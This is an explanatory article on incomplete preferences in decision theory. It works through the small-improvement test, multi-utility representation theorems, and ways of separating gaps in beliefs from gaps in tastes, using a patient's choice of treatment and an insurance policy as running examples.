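# Conflict, ignorance and vagueness as sources of incomplete preferences

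## What is an incomplete preference, and what could cause one?

Decision theory studies how agents choose among options and how they ought to choose. An agent can be a person, a committee or a computer program. The theory usually starts from the agent's preferences, which rank the options two at a time, and it usually assumes that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Economists and philosophers call this assumption completeness. A preference gap is a pair of options that violates completeness, because the agent prefers neither option but is not indifferent between them.

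Incomplete preferences seem common in ordinary life. A patient choosing between two very different treatments may think hard about both and still prefer neither, without regarding them as equally good. Theorists disagree about why this happens. The patient's values may favour different treatments, with no settled way to weigh those values (conflict). She may not know something that would decide the matter (ignorance). Or a concept involved in the comparison, such as "better" or "healthy", may have borderline cases (vagueness). An observer may be unable to tell these causes apart.

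### Preference, indifference and utility

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, the basic relation is weak preference, A ≽ B, which holds when the agent ranks A at least as high as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) when both hold. Completeness requires that at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds for every pair, and there is a gap where neither does.

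The companion requirement, transitivity, is that an agent who weakly prefers A to B, and B to C, must also weakly prefer A to C. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) associates transitivity with rationality and completeness with decisiveness. An agent with incomplete preferences can still be consistent across all the pairs she does rank.

A utility function gives each option a number, so that the agent prefers the option with the higher number and is indifferent between options with the same number. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so an agent whose preferences fit a single utility function in this way has complete preferences.

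When outcomes are uncertain, the relevant number is expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.8. Suppose walking in the sunshine without an umbrella has a utility of 10, carrying an umbrella has a utility of 6 in any weather, and getting wet has a utility of 0. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, while taking it guarantees 6. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the foundations of the idea to Frank Ramsey, who saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of an agent's utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. They showed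 that if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions, including completeness, the agent ranks those lotteries by expected utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness. In a passage quoted at the start of Karni and Vierø's *Comparative Incompleteness* (2022), they allow that it may be "more realistic" to admit a person who can say neither which of two alternatives he prefers nor that they are equally desirable. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a theory that does without the assumption. He thought that completeness, like the other axioms, was inaccurate as a description of people, but that it was also hard to accept as a standard for them. Some decisions concern situations that a person will never face, others are too complex for intuition, and some people will make only rough comparisons. Someone might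 prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea, prefer the lottery once those chances are swapped, and decline to say which chances would make the two options equally good. These reasons differ in kind, since the person who faces a complex decision may have failed to work something out, whereas the person choosing between drinks may already know everything relevant about them.

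### The small-improvement test

Someone who says "I have no preference" may be indifferent between the options, or their preferences may be incomplete. We can find out which by slightly improving one option and asking again. A shopper who is indifferent between two identical umbrellas will take whichever one comes with a small discount. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), contrast this sort of case with a choice between a week in Iceland and a week in Seoul. A better meal on the flight to Reykjavik is unlikely to make a traveller who prefers neither trip settle on Iceland.

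The test relies only on transitivity. Let A+ be the improved version of A, so that A+ ≻ A. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, she would have to prefer A+ to B. If she does not, she was not indifferent between A and B. Since she also preferred neither A nor B to the other, the pair is a gap.

Karni and Vierø define indifference in a way that generalises this. An agent is indifferent between A and B when she prefers exactly the same options to A as to B. The small-improvement test is a search for a counterexample, an option she prefers to one of the pair but not to the other. The definition also explains why it is easy to make mistakes when reasoning about "prefers neither", which, unlike indifference, is not transitive. An agent can lack a preference between A+ and B, and between B and A, while preferring A+ to A.

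Options that differ in kind do not always produce a preference gap. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives an example in which a consumer compares three apples and four oranges with one apple and seven oranges. One consumer may be indifferent between the two bundles, in which case an extra apple in either bundle would make them prefer it. Another may have a gap. Apples and oranges differ in kind for both consumers, so the difference must lie in their preferences.

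### One choice of treatment, told three ways

Karni and Vierø open their paper with a choice between two treatments for a disease. Treatment A should extend the patient's life by 20 years at 70 percent quality of life, and treatment B by 15 years at 90 percent. They suggest that a patient might well find it hard to form a clear preference between the two.

A simple scoring rule makes the difficulty exact. Score length as the number of years divided by 20, so that A gets 1 and B gets 0.75. Score quality as a fraction, 0.70 for A and 0.90 for B. Let w be the weight on length and 1 − w the weight on quality. Then:

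- score of A = w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.70 = 0.70 + 0.30w
- score of B = w × 0.75 + (1 − w) × 0.90 = 0.90 − 0.15w

A scores higher exactly when 0.45w exceeds 0.20, which happens when w is above about 0.444. A patient with one definite weight has a complete ranking. Suppose another patient's weights range from 0.35 to 0.55. Each weight amounts to a utility function, so she has a set of them instead of one. She prefers one treatment to the other only when it scores higher at every weight in her range. A scores higher at the top of the range and B at the bottom, so she prefers neither.

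Next, improve A to 21 years and call it A+. Its score is 0.70 + 0.35w, and the threshold falls to 0.40.

| Weight on length | A: 20 years at 70% | A+: 21 years at 70% | B: 15 years at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.805 | 0.823 | 0.848 |
| 0.444 | 0.833 | 0.856 | 0.833 |
| 0.55 | 0.865 | 0.893 | 0.818 |

A patient with a single weight of 4/9 (about 0.444) is indifferent between A and B, so the extra year makes her prefer A+ to B. A+ and B are equally good at a weight of 0.40, which is within the other patient's range of 0.35 to 0.55, so she still neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

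If A offered more than about 22.4 years, it would beat B at every weight she has, and if it offered fewer than about 18.3 years, B would beat A at every one. Her gap is therefore about four years wide, and a large enough improvement would close it. This makes the test reliable in only one direction. A small improvement that fails to produce a preference shows that there is a gap, but when an improvement does produce one, the agent may have been indifferent or the improvement may have been bigger than the gap. Adding three years to A, for example, would have produced a preference and hidden her gap.

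There are at least three possible explanations for the range from 0.35 to 0.55.

In the first case, the patient's values conflict. She wants to see her grandchildren grow up, which is a reason for the longer life, and she wants to keep walking in the hills, which is a reason for the healthier one. She knows the medical facts and what she values, but she has no settled way to trade one good against the other, and she could accept any weight in the range.

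Suppose instead that a single weight is correct for her, but she does not know what it is. It depends on how much she would mind living at 70 percent, and she has never lived that way. The range now contains the values that weight might have. She cannot put definite probabilities on these values, so she cannot average over them to complete her preference.

Or her difficulty may be that "a good quality of life" is vague. She wants as many good years as possible. Life at 90 percent is clearly good, life at 20 percent clearly is not, and life at 70 percent is borderline. Each weight in the range stands for one acceptable way of drawing the boundary (philosophers call this a sharpening). On this account the concept has no true boundary, so no further medical fact could reveal one.

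The arithmetic is the same in all of these, and in each one the test finds that one more year does not make her prefer A. The test detects the range but does not show what it consists of. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, makes a similar objection to philosophers who use the test to prove that two options cannot be compared. He argues that the test does not distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to vague comparatives such as "better than". The philosopher Ruth Chang lists four familiar explanations of such cases: ignorance, the lack of a scale that measures by how much one option is better, outright incomparability, and indeterminacy. She argues that even together they do not cover every case, and proposes a further relation, parity, for the rest.

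Ignorance seems to explain some incomplete preferences, but not all. Andersson and Herlitz rule it out for the standard examples because no amount of study or expert advice would settle whether, say, music is a higher art than sculpture. This argument does not seem to rule out ignorance for the patient, who may not know how she will feel in five years' time even if her doctors have nothing more to tell her. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), a computer-science paper on college admissions, describes indifference as information and incomparability as "lack of information". That is sensible for a program that holds only part of an applicant's ranking, but as a general account of gaps it would leave out a patient who knows everything relevant and is still torn.

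### Preferences, betterness and forced choices

The gap in the example is in the patient's preferences. Whether either treatment is better for her is a separate question, and much of the philosophical literature is about questions of that kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the test began as an argument about preferences. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Later philosophers applied it to value. In 1986, Joseph Raz gave the example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career does not seem better than the musical one, so Raz concludes that the two original careers are not equally good either.

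The argument for gaps in betterness is harder to establish than the argument for gaps in preference. Its first premise is that neither option is better, and a critic can reply that one is better but nobody can tell which, or that it is indeterminate which is better. The corresponding premise about preferences is only that the agent prefers neither, which the patient can usually report about herself.

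Either kind of gap can also occur without the other. If treatment A is better for the patient but she does not know it, her preferences have a gap even though one treatment is better. Conversely, on an account by Wlodek Rabinowicz, which the encyclopedia describes, it is rationally permissible to prefer either option in some pairs. A patient who firmly prefers B in such a case has no gap in her preferences, although B is not better than A. Trade-offs between length and quality of life are a common test case. Andersson and Herlitz argue that anyone who holds an ethical theory on which individual well-being matters must either find a fault in the small-improvement argument or accept that some longer lives and some healthier lives have no exact ranking.

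A gap is also different from a failure to choose. The patient will probably end up with one treatment or the other, since doing nothing may be worse than both. If she signs the form for B, an observer who equates preference with choice will record that she prefers B and miss the gap. But she may have picked B because it was first on the page. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, mention the extreme case of Sophie in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, whom a camp guard forces to choose which of her two children will live. She does choose, but it would be grotesque to infer a preference from that. They assume that a gap can persist at the moment of the final choice, so that there is no way to know whether the choice was right or wrong.

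Cailloux and Destercke therefore define preference more strictly: an agent prefers one option to another only if she feels an intuitive attraction to it that lasts over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in how the options are presented. By that standard, people often lack a preference between options even when they readily choose one. Cailloux and Destercke report an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues on two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48 percent took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people had to supply a missing figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12 percent gave answers that favoured the complete clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke count such reversals as evidence of incompleteness. The evidence is weaker than that suggests,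 because people with complete preferences would produce the same pattern if one of the two procedures distorted their answers. But the direct choices alone would not have revealed that the method of asking made such a difference.

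## How can a set of utility functions describe a preference with gaps?

The patient in the treatment example has one utility function for each weight, and she ranks one option above another only when all the functions agree. Decision theorists use this unanimity rule to describe incomplete preferences in general, and call a set of functions that fits an agent's preferences under this rule a multi-utility representation.

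### The unanimity rule

For options that involve no uncertainty, the rule for a set U of utility functions is:

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

The agent strictly prefers x to y when every function in the set gives x at least as high a value as y and at least one gives x a higher value. She is indifferent when every function gives them equal values. Her preference has a gap when one function gives x a higher value than y and another gives y a higher value than x.

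Almost any ranking of sure options can be represented by a set of utility functions, because the ranking only has to be transitive and to rank each option at least as high as itself. The set can contain one function for each option z, which assigns 1 to every option that the agent ranks at least as high as z and 0 to the rest. If x ≽ y, transitivity guarantees that every function that assigns 1 to y also assigns 1 to x. If x is not ranked at least as high as y, the function for y assigns 1 to y and 0 to x. These functions are crude, and there may be infinitely many of them. In *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, Evren and Ok (2011) looked for better-behaved sets, such as sets of continuous functions, and found that the requirements were still "surprisingly weak", except when the set has to be finite.

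Lotteries are harder. Write E_p(u) for the expected utility of lottery p according to u. The rule becomes:

p ≽ q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for each function u in U.

Each function must now assign sensible values to every mixture of outcomes as well as to the outcomes themselves, which restricts the preferences the rule can describe.

### The patient with two functions

Suppose the patient has just two utility functions, the scoring rules that give length a weight of 0.35 and 0.55 respectively. Under each, the value of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. The table adds treatments C and D, and a coin flip between A and B.

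| Option | Value at 0.35 | Value at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 20 years at 70% | 0.805 | 0.865 |
| A+: 21 years at 70% | 0.823 | 0.893 |
| B: 15 years at 90% | 0.848 | 0.818 |
| C: 18 years at 85% | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| D: 17 years at 79% | 0.811 | 0.823 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 0.826 | 0.841 |

A patient with gaps can still rank many pairs. She prefers C to A and B because it has a higher value in both columns. She has no preference between C and A+, because C has the higher value in the first column and A+ in the second. She also has gaps between D and A and between D and B, but she prefers both C and A+ to D.

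The last row is more surprising. She prefers neither A nor B to D, but she prefers the coin flip to D because its value is higher in both columns.

### From one function to a set

Von Neumann and Morgenstern anticipated something like a set of utility functions. They wrote in 1944 that without completeness the theory might lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop the idea. Aumann remarked in 1962 that he could not see how to work it out, and he looked instead for a single utility function that respects the agent's preferences in one direction. If she prefers p to q, then p has the higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent, the two are equal. The converse fails, because p can have the higher expected utility when she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent.

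The patient's scoring rule with a weight of 0.45 is a function of this kind. It matches every preference she has, but it also ranks A slightly above B (0.835 against 0.833). A weight of 0.40 also matches all her preferences, but ranks B above A. Someone who saw only one of these functions could not tell which of its rankings were her preferences.

Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that if an agent chooses an option that maximises such a function, she never prefers another available option to it. But the function doesn't identify every option she might choose or show where she is undecided. Aumann published a correction in 1964 because one of his theorems about when the function exists was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

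Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, recovered the whole ranking, gaps included, by replacing the single function with a set. (Truman Bewley had already used a set of probabilities with a single utility function in 1986.) They kept the other standard axioms:

- Preorder: the agent ranks every lottery at least as high as itself, and her preferences are transitive.
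- Independence: if p ≽ q, then mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery r, in the same proportions, preserves the ranking. In symbols, λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r for any λ between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if p₁ ≽ q₁, p₂ ≽ q₂ and so on, and the two sequences of lotteries approach p and q, then p ≽ q.

The preorder axiom keeps the ranking consistent across chains of comparisons. Independence makes it possible to evaluate a lottery by averaging the values of its outcomes. Continuity rules out absolute priorities, such as those of a patient who always prefers the higher chance of survival and considers pain only to break ties. She would prefer a painful operation to a painless one if it gave her any survival advantage, however small, but her preference would reverse once the advantage reached zero. Her preferences are complete, but no set of utility functions can represent them in this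 way.

Dubra and colleagues proved that if the possible prizes form a compact metric space, a preorder satisfies independence and continuity exactly when some set of continuous utility functions represents it under the unanimity rule. Any finite list of prizes forms such a space, and so do all sums of money from zero to a fixed maximum.

### Why the set exists

The proof is geometric and easiest to follow when the number of outcomes is finite. A lottery is then a list of probabilities, one for each outcome, and the difference between two lotteries, p − q, is a list of changes in probability that add up to zero. For example, shifting 0.1 of probability from A to C lowers A's probability by 0.1 and raises C's by 0.1.

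The patient prefers C to A, so by independence, moving ten percentage points of probability from A to C improves any lottery that gives A at least a ten percent chance, whatever else the lottery contains. Moving five or twenty points is also an improvement if A has that much probability. Her ranking of two lotteries therefore depends only on the direction of the difference between them.

Now collect all the favourable differences, along with their positive multiples:

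K = {λ(p − q) : λ > 0 and p ≽ q}.

The sum of two favourable differences is also a favourable difference. If p ≽ q and r ≽ s, independence implies that an even mixture of p and r is at least as good as an even mixture of q and r, which is at least as good as an even mixture of q and s. By transitivity, the first mixture is at least as good as the last. K is therefore a convex cone, a wedge with its point at zero that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary.

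If the agent does not rank p at least as high as q, the difference p − q lies outside the cone. The separating hyperplane theorem then guarantees a plane through zero with the cone on one side and p − q strictly on the other. This plane corresponds to a list of numbers, one for each outcome. If we multiply each change in probability by the number for that outcome and add the results, the total is never negative for a difference in the cone, but it is negative for p − q.

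That list of numbers is a utility function, and the total is E_p(u) − E_q(u). The representing set contains every utility function whose total is never negative on the cone. So p ≽ q holds exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q.

An agent with complete preferences ranks every pair, so for every difference, either it or its opposite is in the cone. The cone therefore takes up at least half the space, and a single plane is enough to describe it. The patient's cone is narrower because it is the overlap of two half-spaces, one for each of her utility functions. Her gaps are the differences that are in neither the cone nor its mirror image.

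### An objection to independence

The patient's preference for the coin flip over D is a problem for anyone who accepts this approach. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes an axiom that forbids such preferences. Under this axiom, an agent who strictly prefers one lottery to another must strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman argues that the agent never receives the lottery itself, only one of its outcomes. The patient will get either A or B, and she prefers neither to D.

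There is also an argument for the coin flip, since on both of her functions it is worth exactly as much as 17.5 years at 80 percent, which is longer and healthier than D. But this assumes that a lottery's value on each function should be the average value of its outcomes, which is the point in dispute. When preferences are complete, Lederman's axiom follows from an uncontroversial dominance principle and doesn't conflict with independence, so the success of independence in ordinary expected utility theory doesn't show that it holds when preferences have gaps. Lederman proves that the two conflict when there are gaps over a rich enough range of trade-offs, and constructs a consistent theory that keeps the axiom and weakens independence.

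Lederman avoids a stronger principle that Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti had studied, under which a gap between two options and a gap between two others imply a gap between the matching mixtures. Let B+ be B with slightly better health. The patient has gaps between A+ and B and between B+ and A, so the principle implies a gap between a coin flip over A+ and B+ and a coin flip over A and B. That is hard to accept, because the first coin flip is the second with both prizes improved. Lederman's axiom allows her to prefer the first coin flip, since she prefers A+ to A.

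### What is unique about the set

A single expected utility function is unique only up to its scale and zero point, like a temperature scale. In a set, the scale and zero point can be chosen separately for each function. For example, doubling every value in the table's first column and then adding 3 would leave every preference unchanged. So the difference between B's value of 0.848 in one column and 0.818 in the other has no meaning by itself.

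Mixtures of the functions are also redundant. The scoring rule with a weight of 0.45 is the even average of the rules at 0.35 and 0.55, and every other weight between those two also gives a weighted average of them. If one option has at least as high a value as another at both ends, it does at every weight in between. The two functions therefore represent the same preference as the whole interval. Adding a function from outside the interval can change the preference. B is better than 18 years at 70 percent at both of the patient's weights, but worse at a weight of 0.60 (0.81 against 0.82), so including that weight would create a new gap between them.

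According to the uniqueness theorem of Dubra and colleagues, two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when they expand into the same larger set. A set is expanded by adding every function that can be made by multiplying its functions by positive numbers, summing them and adding constants, and then adding the limits of all these functions. We therefore cannot tell from an agent's preferences how many functions the agent "really" has, which matters for any account of what the functions stand for.

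The patient's preferences do not determine a best compromise between her two utility functions either. The even average of the two has a weight of 0.45 and favours A. Tripling the values of the function with weight 0.35 changes none of her preferences, but the even average then behaves like a function with weight 0.40 and favours B.

### Ties and the choice of a continuity axiom

Suppose a treatment A* offers about 22.43 years at 70 percent, which ties exactly with B at a weight of 0.35. A* is well ahead at 0.55, so by the unanimity rule the patient prefers it to B. If A* were one day shorter, B would be ahead at 0.35 and she would have a gap. An arbitrarily small change can therefore remove her strict preference, even though her preferences satisfy the continuity axiom.

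Requiring strict preferences to still hold after small enough changes would rule this out. But Karni and Vierø point to David Schmeidler's 1971 theorem, which implies that an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete if they are continuous in both senses and the agent strictly prefers at least one lottery to another. A theory that allows gaps must therefore drop one of the two requirements or, as Karni and Vierø do, take strict preference as basic and define weak preference differently.

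In Evren's version, the agent prefers one lottery to another only if every function in the set gives it a strictly higher value, so there is a gap between A* and B. In the version of Dubra and colleagues, the patient prefers A* to B, but someone who maximised the 0.35 function could still pick B, because that function gives both the same value. Evren's version avoids this because no function gives two lotteries the same value when the agent strictly prefers one of them. If the options include all their mixtures, an option maximises some function in the set exactly when the agent prefers no other option to it.

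The condition about mixtures is important. If only A, B and D are available, D does not rank first under any weight, even though the patient prefers neither A nor B to D. If she can also flip a coin between A and B, she prefers the coin flip to D.

### How far the result extends

When there are finitely many outcomes, the axioms guarantee that some set of utility functions represents the preference. Dubra and colleagues left open whether this holds for an arbitrary set of outcomes if each lottery involves only finitely many of them. Leonetti (2022) settled the question in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*. If the outcomes can be listed one after another, even in an infinite list, the axioms still guarantee a representing set. If there are too many to list, as with all the points on a line, some preferences satisfy the axioms but no set of utility functions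 represents them. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, whose continuity axiom is more demanding because it counts more sequences of lotteries as approaching a limit.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, asked the same question about any collection of things that can be mixed in proportions. Lotteries are one example. Acts, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, are another in the usual frameworks. The theory is not meant for every kind of mixture. For example, few people's preferences over proportions of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy independence.

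They used a weaker continuity axiom. If the agent prefers every mixture of x and y to z, as long as the mixture contains some x, she must rank y itself at least as high as z. Together with independence, this axiom guarantees a representing set of utility functions when the space has countably many dimensions, but there are counterexamples in every space with uncountably many. When the set of prizes is infinite, the lotteries that Dubra and colleagues studied form a space with uncountably many dimensions, so their theorem fails if this weaker axiom replaces theirs.

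McCarthy and colleagues also found an additional condition that works in spaces of any dimension. Roughly, there must be a list of favourable comparisons, possibly infinite, such that the advantage in any other favourable comparison is at most a finite multiple of the advantage in one on the list. This limits how many different orders of magnitude the agent's preferences can involve. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. They leave open whether a strong form of continuity, close to the one Dubra and colleagues assumed, would be enough by itself.

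## How are gaps in beliefs separated from gaps in tastes?

The lotteries in the last section had known probabilities, so a gap between two of them could only come from the agent's utilities. In most real choices, nobody supplies the probabilities. Suppose the patient has finished her treatment, and an insurer offers her a policy that pays $100 if the illness returns within a year and nothing otherwise. She has a preference gap between the policy and $35 in cash. Decision theorists call this a gap in beliefs if she has it because she has no definite view of how likely a relapse is, and a gap in tastes if she knows the probability but has no settled attitude to risk.

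The two labels describe where a gap appears in a formal model, which does not always show what caused it. *Optimal Consumption--Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023), a finance paper, links gaps in beliefs to a lack of knowledge about the market, and gaps in tastes to the investor's own preferences. This is often right, but a patient who does not know how much she would mind living in poor health has a gap in tastes caused by ignorance.

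### States, lotteries and acts

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published the standard framework for this problem in 1963. It has three ingredients:

- A state settles the facts that the agent is uncertain about. Here there are two states, relapse and no relapse.
- A lottery yields prizes with known probabilities, like a roulette wheel.
- An act assigns a lottery to each state.

The policy is an act that yields $100 for certain in one state and $0 for certain in the other. A known 50 percent chance of $100 is a constant act because it yields the same lottery in both states. A payment of $35 in cash is also a constant act. The agent can mix acts state by state. For example, a coin flip between the policy and $40 yields an even chance of $100 or $40 if she relapses and an even chance of $0 or $40 if she does not. The independence axiom therefore applies to acts as it does to lotteries.

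Let π be a probability distribution over the states (a prior) and u a utility function. The value of an act f is its expected utility in each state, averaged over the states:

V(f; π, u) = Σ π(s) × E_f(s)(u), summed over all states s.

Anscombe and Aumann showed that an agent who satisfies their axioms, including completeness, ranks acts by V for a single π and a single u. Without completeness, there are three ways to apply the unanimity rule:

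- Many priors, one utility: f ≻ g exactly when V(f; π, u) > V(g; π, u) for every π in a set Π.
- One prior, many utilities: f ≻ g exactly when V(f; π, u) > V(g; π, u) for every u in a set U.
- Many priors, many utilities: f ≻ g exactly when V(f; π, u) > V(g; π, u) for every π in Π and every u in U.

We can compare them using three versions of the patient. The first is unsure of the probability, which she puts anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, and her utility for x dollars is x. The second is certain that the probability is 0.4 but is unsure about risk, with two utility functions, x and √x. The third has the first patient's range of probabilities and both utility functions.

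The square root function represents caution. With it, a known 50 percent chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5. Getting $25 for sure has the same utility, so $25 is the sure equivalent of that chance. With the utility function x, the sure equivalent of the same chance is $50.

| Choice | Unsure of the probability | Unsure about risk | Unsure of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known 50% chance of $100, or $40 | Prefers the 50% chance | Gap | Gap |
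| Policy, or known 45% chance of $100 | Gap | Prefers the 45% chance | Gap |
| Policy, or $35 | Gap | Gap | Gap |

All three patients have a gap between the policy and cash, so only the other two comparisons can distinguish them. One is between a known 50 percent chance and $40. Neither option depends on whether the patient relapses, so her beliefs about relapse can't cause a gap, which must come from her tastes. The other is between the policy and a known 45 percent chance. Both pay either $100 or nothing, so whatever her attitude to risk, she wants the better chance of $100. She will be undecided only if she does not know which option offers it.

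### Many priors and one utility

Bewley (2002) developed the model with many priors and one utility function in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986. He named the model after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not.

Bewley drops completeness only for uncertainty. He thinks it would be foolish to violate the standard axioms when probabilities are known, because the average results of lotteries approach their expected values if people face them often enough. He sees no comparable justification for completeness when probabilities are unknown. He therefore assumes that an agent who knows the state can rank every pair of lotteries, and that her ranking is the same in every state. Together with the other axioms, this guarantees a single utility function and a closed, convex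 set of priors. If an event has an objective probability that everyone accepts, every prior in the set assigns that probability to the event.

Bewley's agent can therefore rank every pair of acts that involve no subjective uncertainty. The patient who is unsure of the probability values the policy at between $30 and $50, so she has no preference between it and $40. Raising the payout from $100 to $110 changes the range to between $33 and $55, which still includes $40, so the small-improvement test detects the gap in her preferences.

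A set of priors does not produce gaps by itself. Bewley's model has gaps because it also requires unanimity. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a different rule in 1989, under which the agent values each act at its lowest expected utility across the set. The same patient would then value the policy at exactly $30, so she would prefer $35 to the policy and the policy to $25. Her preferences would be complete, even though she dislikes not knowing the probability.

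Unanimity does not determine what the agent does when she has a gap. Bewley adds an inertia assumption, under which she gives up the status quo only for something she prefers. The patient would pay less than $30 for the policy, but once she owned it she would demand more than $50 to sell it. Two people who follow this rule bet against each other only if the lowest probability one gives to the event is above the highest probability the other gives. Bewley thinks this explains why people who disagree so rarely bet. He argues only that inertia is compatible with rationality, not that rationality requires it.

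But inertia is not good evidence of a gap in beliefs. The patient who is unsure about risk would also keep whichever she already had, the policy or the $35, if she followed the same rule. To tell which kind of gap is responsible, we would still have to offer her the comparisons in the top two rows of the table.

### One prior and many utilities

Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, gave axioms for the opposite model, in which the agent has a single prior and all her indecision is in her tastes. This model has a distinctive property, known as reduction. For every act f, there are weights α(s) on the states, adding up to one, such that

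f ∼ Σ α(s) f(s).

The right-hand side is a lottery that mixes the act's possible results in fixed proportions, so Reduction requires every act to have an equivalent with known probabilities. For the patient who is unsure about risk, the policy is exactly as good as a known 40 percent chance of $100. The patient who is unsure of the probability has no such equivalent, because she cannot rank the policy against any known chance of $100 from 30 to 50 percent.

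Adding reduction to the preorder, independence and continuity axioms is enough to produce the single-prior model. Without reduction, those axioms yield a set of functions that add up an act's value state by state, but the value of a prize may depend on the state in which the agent receives it. Reduction removes this dependence. Suppose one of the functions gives two lotteries p and q the same overall value, and consider the act that yields p after a relapse and q otherwise. By reduction, this act has the same value as some mixture of p and q, and therefore the same value as q. So replacing q with p after a relapse makes no difference. The function must therefore rank lotteries the same way in every state, and the states can differ only in weight. These weights are the probabilities, and they cannot be negative because the value of a mixture always lies between the values of its parts.

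Every function in the set must also use the same probabilities. If the policy is equivalent to a known chance α of $100, every function assigns them the same value, so each must assign probability α to a relapse. She can be conflicted about how much $40 is worth compared with a chance of $100, but not about how likely a relapse is.

Ok and colleagues also proved that, under independence and continuity, preferences satisfy a partial completeness property exactly when they fit one of the two pure models. This property allows the agent to be undecided about beliefs or about tastes, but not both. In Bewley's model, she can rank any two lotteries with known probabilities. In the single-prior model, she can always rank a bet against a lottery with the same two prizes.

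We can therefore learn a lot from a single observation. Suppose we know that one of the two pure models describes the patient, and we find that she cannot rank a known 50 percent chance of $100 against $40. This rules out Bewley's model, so she must have an exact probability for every event, including events we have never asked her about. If instead we find one event for which she has no exact probability, she must be able to rank every pair of lotteries. But we have to know beforehand that she does not have both kinds of gap, because either inference would be wrong for the patient who is unsure of both.

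### Many priors and many utilities

In *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) gave two sets of axioms for models with many priors and many utilities. They also gave new axioms for the two pure models, which are special cases. If Π contains a single prior, only the utilities vary, and if U contains a single utility function, the model is Bewley's.

The combined model has two versions. The first, given by the formula above, pairs every prior with every utility function. Nau (2006) points out in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that this version arises naturally when an analyst assesses probabilities and utilities separately. In the second, more general version, the set contains only particular pairs of a prior and a utility function. Nau calls this a "multi-Bayesian" interpretation, because the agent resembles a group of people who each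 have definite beliefs and tastes.

Suppose the patient relies on two advisers and prefers one option to another only when both advisers do. The first, who is cautious, thinks the probability of a relapse is 0.5 and uses the utility function √x. The second thinks it is 0.3 and uses x. The first values the policy at $25 and the second at $30, so the patient has a gap between the policy and any sum from $25 to $30.

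Pairing each probability with each utility function would add a cautious adviser who thought a relapse unlikely and a bold one who thought it likely. Their values for the policy, $9 and $50, would become the ends of the gap. Yet the patient's answers to the two kinds of question that separate beliefs from tastes would stay the same. With or without these two advisers, the patient is undecided between the policy and any known chance of $100 from 30 to 50 percent, and between a known 50 percent chance of $100 and any sum from $25 to $50. Measuring the two gaps separately is therefore not enough to predict the choice between the policy and $40. We also need to know which beliefs go with which tastes.

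Some later work relaxes other restrictions. *Expected Utility in Savage's Framework without the Completeness Axiom* (Borie, 2023) derives the combined model in Leonard Savage's framework. *Multiple tastes and beliefs with an infinite prize space* (Hara and Riella, 2023) addresses the case of infinitely many prizes, which earlier axioms for the combined model did not cover.

### How wide is each gap?

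Karni and Vierø turn the comparisons in the table into measurements. Each one fixes an option and finds the range of alternatives that leaves the agent undecided:

- The belief gap for an event is the range of known chances that she cannot rank against a bet on the event with the same prizes.
- The taste gap for a lottery is the range of sure sums that she cannot rank against the lottery.
- The overall gap for a bet is the range of sure sums that she cannot rank against the bet.

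Take the patient who is unsure of both. She cannot rank the policy against known chances from 0.3 to 0.5, so her belief gap is 0.2 wide. Karni and Vierø prove that in the model with many priors and many utilities, this width always equals the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities in her set, whatever the prizes and utility functions. The reason is simple. If the bet and the lottery both pay x or y, with x greater than y, and the lottery pays x with probability r, the difference in their values is

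(π(E) − r) × (u(x) − u(y)).

The second factor is positive for every utility function that increases with money, so the sign depends only on whether π(E) is above or below r.

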